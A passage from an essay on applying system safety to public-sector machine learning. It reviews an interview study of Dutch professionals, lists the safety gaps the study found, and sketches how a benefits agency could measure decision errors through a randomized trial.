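Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, came closer to daily practice by interviewing 12 Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise machine learning for public decisions. They compared the answers with what system safety would lead one to expect. Several things were missing from the professionals' accounts:

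- explicit safety goals and constraints
- attention to the wider organisation when designing the system
- a control structure for safety
- the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk.

A dozen interviews cannot show how common these gaps are, and interviewees may do things they do not mention. Delfos and colleagues also assumed from the start that system safety is the right way to look at machine learning, so they were bound to notice where its concepts were absent. Even so, the first item on the list is troubling, because an agency that has never written down what its system must not do cannot tell when the system has done it.

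Benefits agencies could supply the missing evidence more easily than airlines, because wrong decisions are common enough to count. An agency could carry out a hazard analysis, change its process in a randomly chosen half of its offices, and have officers check 10,000 decisions by hand from each half. If they found 200 wrong decisions under the old process and 150 under the new one, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 trials, provided the decisions were independent. Errors within an office probably share causes, so the agency would need many offices as well as many decisions. The officers would also have to check each decision against payslips and the law rather than the agency's own rules, which can be wrong, as Robodebt's were.
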